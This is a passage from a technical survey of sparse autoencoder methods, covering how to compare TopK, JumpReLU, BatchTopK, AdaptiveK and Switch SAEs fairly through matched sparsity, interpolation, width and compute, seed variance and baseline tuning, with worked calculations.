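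### TopK and JumpReLU since 2025

*SAEBench* ranked the two designs in the opposite order to the Gemma 2 9B study. At an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK, which shares its budget of active latents across a batch of tokens, performed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs and standard ReLU SAEs. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the SAEBench collection covers one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents. The Gemma 2 9B study used a larger model, more layers and wider dictionaries. Any of these differences could reverse a narrow lead, and so could a difference in training length if the original JumpReLU method needs billions of tokens. Both studies rank TopK and JumpReLU above Gated SAEs.

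Later work mostly treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as equals. *Sparse but Wrong* uses both because researchers consider both state of the art. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, the two had roughly the same reconstruction error and similar latent quality. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested version of BatchTopK, but not plain TopK. It trains its SAEs on 500 million tokens by default and uses the original window width of 0.001 for JumpReLU, so the slow start that the LessWrong post describes might affect its results. But it trains JumpReLU towards a target L0, which may change how quickly L0 falls.

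The two designs are also more alike in use than in training. After training, *Sparse but Wrong* converts each BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. A true JumpReLU SAE instead has a separate threshold for each latent, which should help if some features are naturally stronger or noisier than others. In the LessWrong post's tests at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that could use 16 latents to detect a concept performed better with Anthropic-style JumpReLU SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs, but only at high L0. The authors think that separate thresholds stay near the right level for each latent even when the SAE as a whole has too many active latents.

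Public collections use both designs. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, which has more than 400 SAEs across the Gemma 2 models, while the Llama Scope SAEs were trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU. Ease of training probably affects the choice at least as much as the small differences in error do. The LessWrong post suggests that most practitioners avoided JumpReLU because BatchTopK was much easier to train.

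## How to compare dictionaries whose sparsity is set in different ways

Researchers can set the L0 of a TopK SAE directly, but they learn the L0 of an L1-trained SAE only after training it. The two therefore rarely have the same L0 by chance, so researchers have to match their L0s before comparing their reconstruction errors.

*From States to Dynamics* compares eight SAE architectures, each with 8,192 latents, to find which gives the clearest signal in an Othello model's activations that a move was illegal. At the architectures' default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. The highest value is more than three times the number of entries in an activation (512). If one of these SAEs had detected illegal moves better than another, the reason could have been its architecture or that it used up to 56 times as many active latents.

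To match the SAEs, the researchers therefore first found the configuration of each architecture with the best average score on four measures: variance explained, loss recovered, and two tests of how well the latents track the board. They used the average L0 of these eight configurations, 219.16, as the common target. For each architecture, they then chose the trained SAE whose L0 was closest to the target on a logarithmic scale, regardless of its score.

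The SAEs in the final comparison had an L0 between 184 and 260. That is a large improvement, but the highest value is still 1.42 times the lowest. If FVU is inversely proportional to the square root of L0, which is plausible, the SAE with an L0 of 184 would have an FVU 19% higher than the SAE with an L0 of 260, even if their designs were equally good.

The target L0 also depends on which architectures are compared. An ordinary average gives more weight to high values than a logarithmic one would. One design, which activates latents according to their angle with learned prototypes, could not exceed an L0 of about 183, and this kept the target from being higher. Other differences remained after matching, since five of the SAEs were public ones trained on raw activations, while the researchers trained the other three on standardised activations. The Gated SAE gave the best signal, ranking an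 illegal move above a legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the raw activations. Matching makes L0 a less likely explanation for that result, but it doesn't show that gating is the cause.

### Interpolating between trained SAEs

The Othello study chose the nearest SAE from those already trained. A researcher with several SAEs of each kind can do better by estimating the error at exactly the target L0. Suppose that one L1-trained SAE has an L0 of 90 and an FVU of 0.20, another has an L0 of 160 and an FVU of 0.15, and the rival TopK SAE has *k* = 128. Drawing a straight line between the two points on logarithmic axes gives

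$$\ln E = \ln E_1 + \frac{\ln(L/L_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}\,\ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}$$

where *L* is the target L0 and *E* is the estimated error. Here the fraction is 0.352/0.575, or 0.61, so

$$E = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.20}\right)^{0.61} \approx 0.168$$

If the TopK SAE has an FVU of 0.16 at *k* = 128, it is about 5% better. Interpolating between the same two points on ordinary axes would give 0.173 and make the TopK SAE look nearly 8% better.

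Interpolation usually works better on logarithmic axes because the curve flattens as L0 rises, and a straight line on ordinary axes cuts across the bend. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs for Gemma-7B's attention outputs, the SAE with an L0 of 25.1 left 17.0% of the loss unrecovered, and the one with an L0 of 97.3 left 7.5%. Interpolating between them to an L0 of 50.3 gives 11.2% on logarithmic axes and 13.7% on ordinary ones. The SAE actually trained at that L0 left 10.5%. Even the better estimate is about 6% too high, which would be enough to create a false lead between closely matched dictionaries. The points on either side of the target should therefore be closer together than the factor of four in this example.

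A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* found plots of L0 against error much easier to read with both axes on logarithmic scales. When error is measured by a language model's prediction loss, another commenter recommends taking the logarithm of the increase over the model's original loss. The total loss includes a large part unrelated to the SAE, so its logarithm would barely change.

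Interpolation requires at least two SAEs, with L0 values on either side of the target, and the right values of λ are hard to guess. In the same Gemma-7B results, halving λ from 0.00002 to 0.00001 more than tripled L0. When one of the designs is TopK, fewer SAEs are needed if the other design is trained first, its L0 is measured, and *k* is set to the nearest whole number. The TopK SAE needs to be trained with this *k*, because changing *k* after training makes its reconstructions worse.

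### Putting the target in the loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues can train JumpReLU SAEs on L0 directly, because their method estimates how the number of active latents responds to each threshold. The same estimate makes it possible to aim for a chosen L0. Instead of penalising every active latent, the loss penalises the distance from a target *L*\*:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L^*}-1\right)^2$$

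With λ = 1 and a target of 128, an L0 of 160 adds 0.0625 to the loss. The slope of the penalty shows how strongly it discourages one more active latent:

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\left(\frac{L_0}{L^*}-1\right)$$

At an L0 of 160, the slope is about 0.004. It falls to zero at the target and becomes negative below it, so activating more latents reduces the penalty for an SAE that is too sparse.

Training should settle at an L0 slightly above the target, *L*\*, because at the target an extra active latent still reduces the squared error while the slope of the penalty is zero. A larger λ reduces this overshoot. λ therefore controls only how closely the SAE keeps to the target, and no longer determines where it ends up on the curve.

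It also matters whether L0 in the penalty is a batch average or the count for a single token. If *c* is the count for a token, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(c-L^*)^2 = (\mathbb{E}\,c-L^*)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

A penalty on the number of active latents for each token also penalises variation in that number between tokens, which pushes a JumpReLU SAE towards the fixed number used by a TopK SAE. Penalising the batch average instead avoids this effect.

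### A controller for the sparsity penalty

A target in the loss doesn't help with ordinary L1-trained SAEs, which have no threshold through which to train L0. *SynthSAEBench* solves this by leaving the loss as it is and adjusting λ during training, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. It multiplies the initial λ by a number *m*, which it updates after every batch:

1. Update a running average of L0, giving the new batch a weight of 1% and the previous average 99%. This removes most of the random variation between batches.
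2. Update a second running average, of how much the smoothed L0 changes per step, giving the newest change a weight of 5%.
3. Check whether the smoothed L0 is moving towards the target. If it is, set the gain *g* to 0.01. If not, set it to 1.
4. Calculate the size of the adjustment from the smoothed value *L̄* and the target *L*\*:

$$\Delta = 0.0003\; g\, \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar L-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

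5. Multiply *m* by 1 + Δ if the smoothed L0 is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below, and keep *m* between 0.01 and 100.

Suppose the target L0 is 25 and the smoothed L0 is 30 and still rising. The relative distance is 0.2, tanh(2) is 0.96, and λ rises by 0.029% in that step. If this continued for 1,000 steps, λ would rise by about a third. Once L0 starts to fall, the adjustment becomes a hundred times smaller. Without this change, λ would keep rising quickly until L0 reached 25. By then λ would be too high, and L0 would fall well below the target.

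The tanh limits each adjustment to 0.03%, however far L0 is from the target. Doubling λ therefore takes at least 2,300 steps, and multiplying it by 100 takes about 15,400. These experiments are long enough for that, since they train on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 195,000 steps. A much shorter run might end before λ reached the value that gives the target L0.

The controller starts immediately for JumpReLU SAEs. For L1-trained SAEs, λ rises steadily over the first third of training before the controller takes over. The learning rate falls to zero over the last third, so a late correction to λ has little time to take effect.

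Reaching a target L0 takes one run instead of a sweep over λ, which made it practical for *SynthSAEBench* to train each design at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds per value. But the controller changes λ during training, so two SAEs may finish with the same L0 after training under penalties of very different strength, and the earlier part of training could still affect the dictionary. The controller also measures L0 on training batches, so a comparison still needs each SAE's L0 on the evaluation data.

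### Width, compute and tokens

Comparing SAEs at equal L0 is unfair if one had twice as many directions to choose from. Researchers therefore usually compare dictionaries of equal width, but these can require different amounts of training compute, because a training step takes longer in some designs than in others. Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched training compute instead, by giving the L1-trained SAEs 50% more latents than the Gated ones. At that ratio, a Gated SAE with 131,072 latents would be compared with an L1-trained SAE with 196,608.

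Comparing methods at equal width shows which makes better use of a dictionary of a given size, which matters to someone who has to store the dictionary or explain its latents, while comparing them at equal compute shows which makes better use of a given amount of training compute. Because extra width normally reduces error at a given L0, the Gated SAEs would probably have won by more at equal width. If a method wins only at equal width, its lead may come from using more computation.

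The amount of training data can differ too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses both public TopK SAEs and new ones for the same two layers of Pythia-70M:

| | Public SAEs | New SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Active latents | 16 | 32 |
| Training data | 8.2 billion tokens | 0.2 billion activations |
| FVU, layer 3 | 0.125 | about 0.109 |
| FVU, layer 4 | 0.148 | about 0.155 |

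The paper concludes only that the new SAEs reconstruct their layers about as well as the public ones, which is enough for its purposes. These numbers are not a basis for choosing between the two training recipes, because the new SAEs use twice as many latents per token, which lowers their error, but have half the width and were trained on about a fortieth of the data, which raises it. Which set is better also depends on which of the two FVUs is used.

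Training length can also reverse the order of two methods, not just change the gap between them, if one improves as slowly at first as the original JumpReLU recipe reportedly does. Plotting each method's error against training tokens would show whether the curves have flattened.

### Tuning the baseline

Researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than the baseline it is meant to replace. They try different learning rates and starting values until the new method works well, then train the baseline with settings from an earlier paper. Part of the reported gain may then come from the extra tuning.

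Gao and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated the best values to larger ones. This takes much less compute than a search at full size, and it is practical for the baseline too. Using a single learning rate for every design may be unfair, because the best rate can depend on the loss and the width. The Othello study, for example, used 0.0003 for most of the SAEs it trained, but set the rate for its TopK family according to dictionary size, which gave 0.000283.

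*SynthSAEBench* trains every design with the same learning rate, batch size, width and number of samples, but tunes the starting threshold and window width of the JumpReLU SAEs to suit synthetic data. It also protects each design against dead latents in a different way. BatchTopK uses the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, L1-trained SAEs have only the gradual rise in λ, and Matryoshka SAEs use a new auxiliary loss. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary so that each can reconstruct the activation alone.) Using the best known recipe for each design is reasonable, since a user would do the same, but the ranking then compares whole recipes and can't show which part of a recipe made the difference.

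Dead latents should be counted at every L0, because they can affect one end of a curve more than the other. In *SynthSAEBench*, they became more common in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, and much more common in Matryoshka SAEs. A new auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them, and it improved the Matryoshka SAEs most at low L0. Many of the latents counted as dead still activated occasionally, so the count also depends on how long a latent must go without activating to be considered dead.

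### How much FVU varies between runs

A difference between two SAEs means little if retraining either one could reverse it. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the lowest and highest FVU among the eight TopK runs differed by only about 0.3% at layer 3 and 1% at layer 4.

Six of those eight runs started from different random weights. The other two shared their starting weights but saw the training data in different orders. All eight used the same text, learning rate, width and *k*, and they subtracted the same mean and divided by the same scale. They also shared the coefficient of the auxiliary loss, which the researchers calculated from the dead latents of all eight runs together. This link between the runs probably mattered little, since at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead in any run at the recorded checkpoints. The range therefore covers the effects of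 random starting weights and, to a small extent, data order, but not the effects of new training text or a different learning rate.

For SAEs like these, one run of each method would be enough to establish a 10% difference in FVU, but not a 0.5% difference at layer 4. The FVU of L1-trained and JumpReLU SAEs is likely to vary more because their L0 also changes from run to run. With the square-root relation used above, a 2% difference in L0 changes FVU by about 1%.

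The evaluation sample affected FVU more than the seed did. The paper measured the same eight SAEs on 512 positions from held-out text and on about a million activations. At layer 3, FVU was about 0.109 on the smaller sample and 0.113 on the larger one, a difference roughly ten times the range between runs on either sample. Evaluating both methods on the same tokens largely avoids this problem, because a sample that is easy for one SAE to reconstruct is probably easy for the other.

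Other scores can be less stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin evaluated the same SAE repeatedly with different seeds and found considerable noise in the SAEBench measures. Two of them, which test how well an SAE isolates a concept or removes a spurious correlation, failed several of the paper's checks at their standard settings. Runs with similar FVU can also find different latents. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

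### Reading a matched table

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) introduce an SAE that learns which latents belong to which image class as it trains. They compare it with existing designs on ImageNet, using 768-entry embeddings from the image model CLIP. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 380, and the figures are averages over five seeds. The FVU column is one minus the FVE they report.

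| Architecture | L0 | FVE | FVU | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 383.3 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 58% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 380.7 | 0.977 | 0.023 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 381.1 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 71% |
| TopK | 380.0 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 46% |
| Matryoshka | 381.0 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 38% |
| ClasSAE | 379.5 | 0.934 | 0.066 | 100% |
| Standard (L1) | 345.9 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 67% |

The standard SAE is the only one in this table that clearly missed the target L0, because the researchers could set its L0 only approximately, by tuning the L1 coefficient. Its lower L0 puts it at a small disadvantage. Under the square-root relation, raising its L0 to 380 would reduce its FVU from 0.101 to about 0.096. For the same increase to close the gap with TopK, FVU would have to fall roughly as the thirteenth power of L0, which isn't credible. The mismatch in L0 therefore doesn't explain why the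 standard SAE came last.

Tuning might explain part of it. All the designs had the same learning rate, and the L1 penalty reached full strength after 300 steps, whereas *SynthSAEBench* raises it over a third of the run. The paper includes the comparison only to show that ClasSAE is in a reasonable range, so there was little reason to search for the best possible baseline. Using the table to compare the baselines with each other would require that search.

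TopK has about 7,500 live latents and BatchTopK about 11,700, so BatchTopK's small lead could come from having more usable directions rather than from sharing its budget across a batch. JumpReLU has about half the FVU of BatchTopK with fewer live latents, about 9,500, so a higher live count doesn't explain its lead. These counts include only latents that activated on at least one validation image, so some of the missing latents may be rarely active rather than dead.

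ClasSAE with shuffled labels selects latents in the same way as BatchTopK, but its training also uses the class labels to adjust which latents the encoder selects. Shuffled labels contain no useful information, yet this SAE's FVU is 15% lower than BatchTopK's. If an incidental change to training can lower FVU that much, the 10% gap between BatchTopK and TopK is weak evidence about their activation rules, even though it is large compared with the variation between seeds.

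The biggest problem is the target L0 of 380, which is half the embedding's dimension. In GPT-2 small, SAEs began to use dense latents when L0 reached about a third of the dimension, so this table may rank methods in a range where the codes are hardly sparse. JumpReLU's large lead here also differs from the near ties reported for language models and synthetic data. A second table at an L0 of 40 would show whether that lead remains at a lower L0.

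Stępień and colleagues sensibly left one design, Top-AFA, out of their ranking. Top-AFA chooses its own number of active latents for each input, so forcing it to an L0 of 380 would have defeated its purpose. It averaged 1,184 active latents and had the highest FVE of all the designs, 0.991. The comparison also does not match compute, since the ClasSAE variants took about an hour to train and the other designs took less than ten minutes.

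### Reporting the size of a gain

The same improvement can sound large or small depending on how a paper describes it. Take the baseline curve from the interpolation example, with an FVU of 0.168 at an L0 of 128 and 0.150 at an L0 of 160. Suppose that a new method reaches 0.150 at an L0 of 128. A paper could accurately report any of the following:

- The new method explains 1.8 percentage points more of the variance.
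- It leaves 11% less variance unexplained at the same L0.
- It needs 20% fewer active latents for the same error.

The conversion between the last two depends on the slope of the curve. If FVU is proportional to L0 raised to the power −*a*, and the new method multiplies the error by *r* at equal L0, it multiplies L0 by *r*^(1/*a*) at equal error. Here *r* is 0.894 and *a* is 0.5, so L0 is multiplied by 0.8, a saving of 20%. On a flatter curve, where extra latents reduce the error less, the same reduction in error corresponds to a larger saving in L0. With *a* = 0.25, the saving would be 36%.

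Which form is better depends on how someone will use the dictionary. Reporting both takes one extra line, provided the baseline curve extends far enough to reach the new method's error.

Percentages of explained variance are hard to compare near the top of the scale. In the ClasSAE table, going from BatchTopK to JumpReLU raises FVE by only 1.3 percentage points but cuts the unexplained variance (FVU) almost in half. Three decimal places may be too few here, because an FVU reported as 0.014 could be anything from 0.0135 to 0.0145, a range of about 7%.

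### When the curves cross

Sometimes one method is better at low L0 and another at high L0. Suppose that method P has an FVU of 0.30 at an L0 of 40 and 0.15 at an L0 of 160, while method Q has 0.33 and 0.12 at the same two L0 values. If we join each method's two points with a straight line on logarithmic axes, the lines cross at an L0 of about 61. P would therefore look better in a study that tested only an L0 of 50, and Q in one that tested only an L0 of 100.

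Which method has the lower average error depends on the range we average over. If we average the logarithm of the error ratio between 40 and 160, Q's error is about 6% lower. Between 40 and 80, P's is about 2% lower. The person choosing the range often prefers one of the methods, and this could bias the choice.

The useful result is the L0 at which the two curves cross and which method leads on each side. The combined frontier then consists of P's dictionaries below an L0 of 61 and Q's above it, and a user who knows what L0 they need can choose between them. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that sufficiently low L0 values are not all equally valid, although trade-off plots seem to imply that they are. If so, a method's lead at very low L0 may be in a range that nobody should use.

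Poor training can also make the curves cross. If Q's SAEs have many dead latents at an L0 of 40, as the Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* did at an L0 of 15, a better auxiliary loss might lower that end of the curve and remove the crossing. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the methods differ by less near it than the variation between seeds.

### One number for a whole curve

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes fitting a formula to each method's curve and comparing the fitted constants. It measures error by the "performance hit", which is the increase in a language model's loss when reconstructions replace activations, divided by the increase when the mean activation replaces them. A perfect SAE has a hit of 0, and one that always outputs the mean has a hit of 1. It measures sparsity as 1/L0, so denser SAEs lie closer to the origin of the plot.

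The post's preferred formula is the Hill curve, which biologists use for responses that rise and then level off. In terms of L0, it is

$$H = \frac{1}{1+(L_0/h)^n}$$

where *H* is the performance hit and *h* is the L0 at which the hit is one half. With *n* fixed at 1, only *h* remains to be fitted, so a frontier of four SAEs is enough. The result is easy to interpret because *H* then depends only on L0/*h*. If one method has half the *h* of another, it needs half as many active latents at every level of error.

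Real curves don't always have the same *n*. Using published results for Gated and L1-trained SAEs, the post fits both constants. For the residual stream, they are equivalent to an *h* of 0.96 and an *n* of 1.01 for the L1-trained SAEs, and an *h* of 0.16 and an *n* of 0.816 for the Gated ones. The post summarises its fits by saying that one constant improves by a factor of five or six while the exponent falls by a factor of about 1.3. But *h* is below 1 in both cases, so the factor of six describes SAEs that use less than one latent per token. The fitted curves give more useful comparisons at lower levels of error:

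| Performance hit | L0, L1-trained | L0, Gated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 17.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 91 | 44 | 2.0 |

In the range where people use SAEs, the advantage is a factor of two or three and shrinks as the error falls, so no single constant can describe it. Fitted curves with different exponents must also cross somewhere, though possibly far outside the range of the data.

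The formula has no theory behind it. The post also considers a straight line and a power law, and reports that some of the author's results looked more like quadratics. A fitted constant is convenient when a study has five or six nearly overlapping curves that are hard to tell apart on a plot. The study should also report the points and the range of L0 they cover, so that readers can check the fit.

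### A checklist for comparisons

- Choose a range of L0 that every method can reach and that is well below the dimension of the activations, and train each method at several points in it.
- Measure L0 and error for all the SAEs on the same tokens, using the selection rule that users will apply.
- Interpolate between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes, and don't extend a curve past its last point.
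- Match either width or training compute, and say which. Match the training data too.
- Spend as much effort tuning the baseline as the new method.
- Report the share of live latents at every point, with the definition of a dead latent.
- Train several seeds, and say what changes between runs.
- Give the gain both as error at equal L0 and as L0 at equal error, and give the crossing point if there is one.

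## Variable budgets, wider dictionaries and changes to training

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs improved on L1-trained ones by changing how an SAE selects its active latents and sets their values. Researchers have also tried to lower the error at a given L0 by letting the number of active latents vary with the input, training wider dictionaries, reducing the compute that wide dictionaries need, or changing how the encoder learns or searches for latents. The size of each gain depends on what the researchers held fixed when measuring it.

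### BatchTopK

A TopK SAE with *k* = 32 uses 32 latents on every token, however complicated the activation is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this rule during training. For a batch of *B* tokens, BatchTopK pools the scores of all latents on all tokens, keeps the *B* × *k* highest, and sets the rest to zero. The average is still *k* active latents per token, but one token can use far more than another.

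In an example batch of two tokens with *k* = 2, the first token has scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and the second has 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two highest scores on each token, so it drops the 3 but keeps the 0.4. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the whole batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1.5. If the directions are at right angles and every score is the correct value for its latent, the total squared error is 9.3 with TopK and 0.46 with BatchTopK.

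After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this selection with a single threshold for all latents, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. Their training batches had 4,096 tokens, so with *k* = 32 each batch keeps 131,072 values, and the smallest of these should hardly change between batches.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with *k* = 16, 32 and 64, training each SAE on a billion tokens. The BatchTopK and TopK SAEs used the same learning rate and auxiliary loss, so this comparison is closely matched. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had a lower normalised MSE and downstream loss than TopK at most widths from 3,072 to 24,576. It also beat TopK at every *k* on Gemma 2 2B. The paper shows these gains as curves but doesn't give their size in numbers.

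On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower MSE and lower downstream loss than JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower MSE at every *k*, but lower downstream loss only at *k* = 16. The JumpReLU SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they trained on only 1 billion tokens, half of what the original recipe reportedly needs.

In the tests, BatchTopK used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the start token, which carries little information, but most of the gain must come from moving latents between ordinary tokens. With *k* = 32 and sequences of 128 tokens, using one latent on the start token frees 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens.

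BatchTopK is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, applies it in every SAE it trains.

### AdaptiveK

BatchTopK gives more latents to tokens with many high scores. AdaptiveK, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, predicts how complex a text is and sets the budget before it selects any latents.

The method starts with 250,000 texts. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, rates each one from 0 to 10 for complexity, combining scores for vocabulary, syntax, density of ideas and three other qualities. A linear formula, fitted by ridge regression, then learns to predict the rating from the activation at the text's last token. On Gemma-2-2B its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings. With the default settings, a predicted rating *c* gives a budget of

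$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}$$

A rating of 3.18 gives 95 active latents and a rating of 8.91 gives 294. The lowest and highest ratings give 34 and 306, so the budget never reaches its nominal limits of 20 and 320. Training starts by fitting the complexity formula, then fits the SAE with the formula frozen, and finally adjusts both together.

Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other designs on eight language models. They report that AdaptiveK had lower squared error, less unexplained variance and higher cosine similarity at equivalent sparsity on all eight models. Every SAE had 16,384 latents and trained on the same 250,000 activations, so the comparison matches width and data, but not L0. On Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK averaged 214 active latents, while the TopK SAEs on either side of it had 160 and 320, so comparing them at the same L0 requires interpolating on the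 plot.

The short training is a bigger problem. With batches of 2,048, the SAEs trained for 122 steps, on about a two-thousandth of the data that *SAEBench* used. In a TopK SAE with *k* = 20, the average latent would have been active only about 300 times during training. The paper also reports a lower error than TopK at every *k*, apparently including 320 and 640. A well-trained TopK SAE with three times as many active latents should easily have the lower error, so the baselines were probably far from converged. The comparison may mostly measure how fast each design learns in its first hundred steps.

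The paper's own variations on the method suggest that adapting the budget adds little. Changing the steepness of the formula, which is 6 by default, makes the budgets more or less equal across texts:

| Steepness | Lowest and highest *k* | Average *k* | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 and 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96 and 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 and 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

The steepest formula uses 23% more latents than the flattest (232 compared with 188), which should improve the FVE even if adapting the budget has no effect. In another experiment, raising the upper limit from 320 to 480 increased the average *k* from 214 to 313 and the FVE from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, the extra latents should raise the FVE from 0.738 to about 0.752. It rose only to 0.742, so spreading the budgets more widely seems to have cancelled most of the benefit. Differences this small could be noise, though.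 Elsewhere the paper gives the FVE of the default setting as 0.80 instead of 0.743, a gap larger than any in the table.

Yao and colleagues present AdaptiveK as a way to avoid training many SAEs to find the right sparsity, but users still have to choose the limits of the budget. Doubling the upper limit to 640 nearly doubled the average *k*, from 214 to 415.

### A scaling law for width and sparsity

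Widening a dictionary usually reduces error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling. They then fitted one formula for the normalised MSE of an SAE with *n* latents, *k* of them active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The coefficients are α = −0.50, β*ₖ* = 0.26, β*ₙ* = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second depends only on *k*, so it sets a floor that widening the dictionary can't lower.

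For 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, ln *n* is 11.78 and ln *k* is 3.47. The first exponent is

$$-0.50 + 0.26(3.47) - 0.017(11.78) - 0.042(3.47)(11.78) \approx -1.51$$

which gives 0.22. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.085(3.47), or −1.61, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is therefore about 0.42.

| Latents | *k* | Falls with width | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
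| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Rounding in the published coefficients could shift these totals by about 3%. The totals apply to the rescaled activations that Gao and colleagues use, not to raw activations.

Making the dictionary eight times as wide reduces the error by 15% at *k* = 32, while using four times as many active latents reduces it by 20%. To get the 20% reduction from width alone, an SAE with *k* = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents, 19 times the original number. Width also helps more when *k* is higher, because γ is negative. Doubling the number of latents cuts the first term by 11% at *k* = 32 and by 14% at *k* = 128.

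The floor can't hold at every width, since an infinitely wide SAE would need only one active latent. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary learns so slowly that its contribution looks constant over the widths they tested. The law also holds only for small *k*.

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing MSE between widths isn't fair, since a wider dictionary allows more information through the same number of active latents. The description-length formula from the section on sparsity measures gives a rough estimate of how much more. At 7 bits per value, an SAE with 131,072 latents and *k* = 32 needs at most about 768 bits per token. Widening it to 1,048,576 latents raises this to 864 bits, while raising *k* to 128 instead raises it to 3,072. By this measure, widening the dictionary reduces error with far fewer extra bits than raising *k*,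 but a wider dictionary takes more storage and has more latents to explain.

### Width in two public collections

The 256 Llama Scope SAEs come in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072, both with 50 active latents. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the wider SAEs had higher explained variance and lower downstream loss. The paper measures explained variance against a baseline of zero, which doesn't affect this ranking.

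A wider SAE might reduce error only by giving common combinations of features their own latents. As a counterexample, He and colleagues describe a latent in the wider SAE at layer 15 that was active only on text about Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower SAEs covered historical movements in general. They take this as a sign that wider SAEs can learn new features. However, this is one example, and a general latent that has split into more specific ones could look the same.

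Wider SAEs were not always better among the Qwen3-1.7B SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. These SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. For attention outputs, the wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer than the narrower ones. At layer 2, the wider attention SAEs also had an unusually low FVE at both L0 targets.

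The paper suggests that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces. But a dictionary of 65,000 latents could copy all 16,000 latents of the narrower one and leave the rest unused, so it should never do worse. Training must have failed to find a solution at least that good. One possible cause is the learning rate, which was the same for every SAE in the collection. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training still converges falls with the square root of the width, so a dictionary four times as wide might need a rate half as high.

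Doubling L0 in the same collection barely changed the average FVE, although it generally improved the model's predictions. A few activations with very large norms may explain this, at least for the SAEs trained on the activations passed between layers. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held almost all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B. If Qwen3-1.7B is similar, the FVE of these SAEs would be close to its maximum at either L0, however well they reconstructed the remaining variance.

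### Switch SAEs

Wider dictionaries take much more compute to train. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the dictionary width, so a dictionary eight times as wide needs nearly four times as many tokens. The encoder also computes eight times as many scores per token, so its total training compute is about 31 times the original.

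*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide et al., 2024) reduces this computation by dividing the dictionary among several small TopK SAEs, called experts. A small network called a router gives each expert a probability, and only the most probable expert processes the activation, so the SAE doesn't have to compute the other experts' scores. The SAE multiplies the chosen expert's output by its probability so that gradients can train the router. An extra loss term favors spreading activations evenly across the experts.

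The position of Switch SAEs on the plot depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small on about 820 million tokens, with L0 values from 8 to 128, and compared them in two ways:

| | Equal computation per activation | Equal total width |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs | 24,576 latents | 24,576 latents |
| Switch SAEs | 2 to 8 experts with 24,576 latents each | 16 to 128 experts sharing 24,576 latents |
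| Error of Switch compared with TopK | lower | higher |
| Error of Switch compared with ReLU and Gated | lower | mostly lower |

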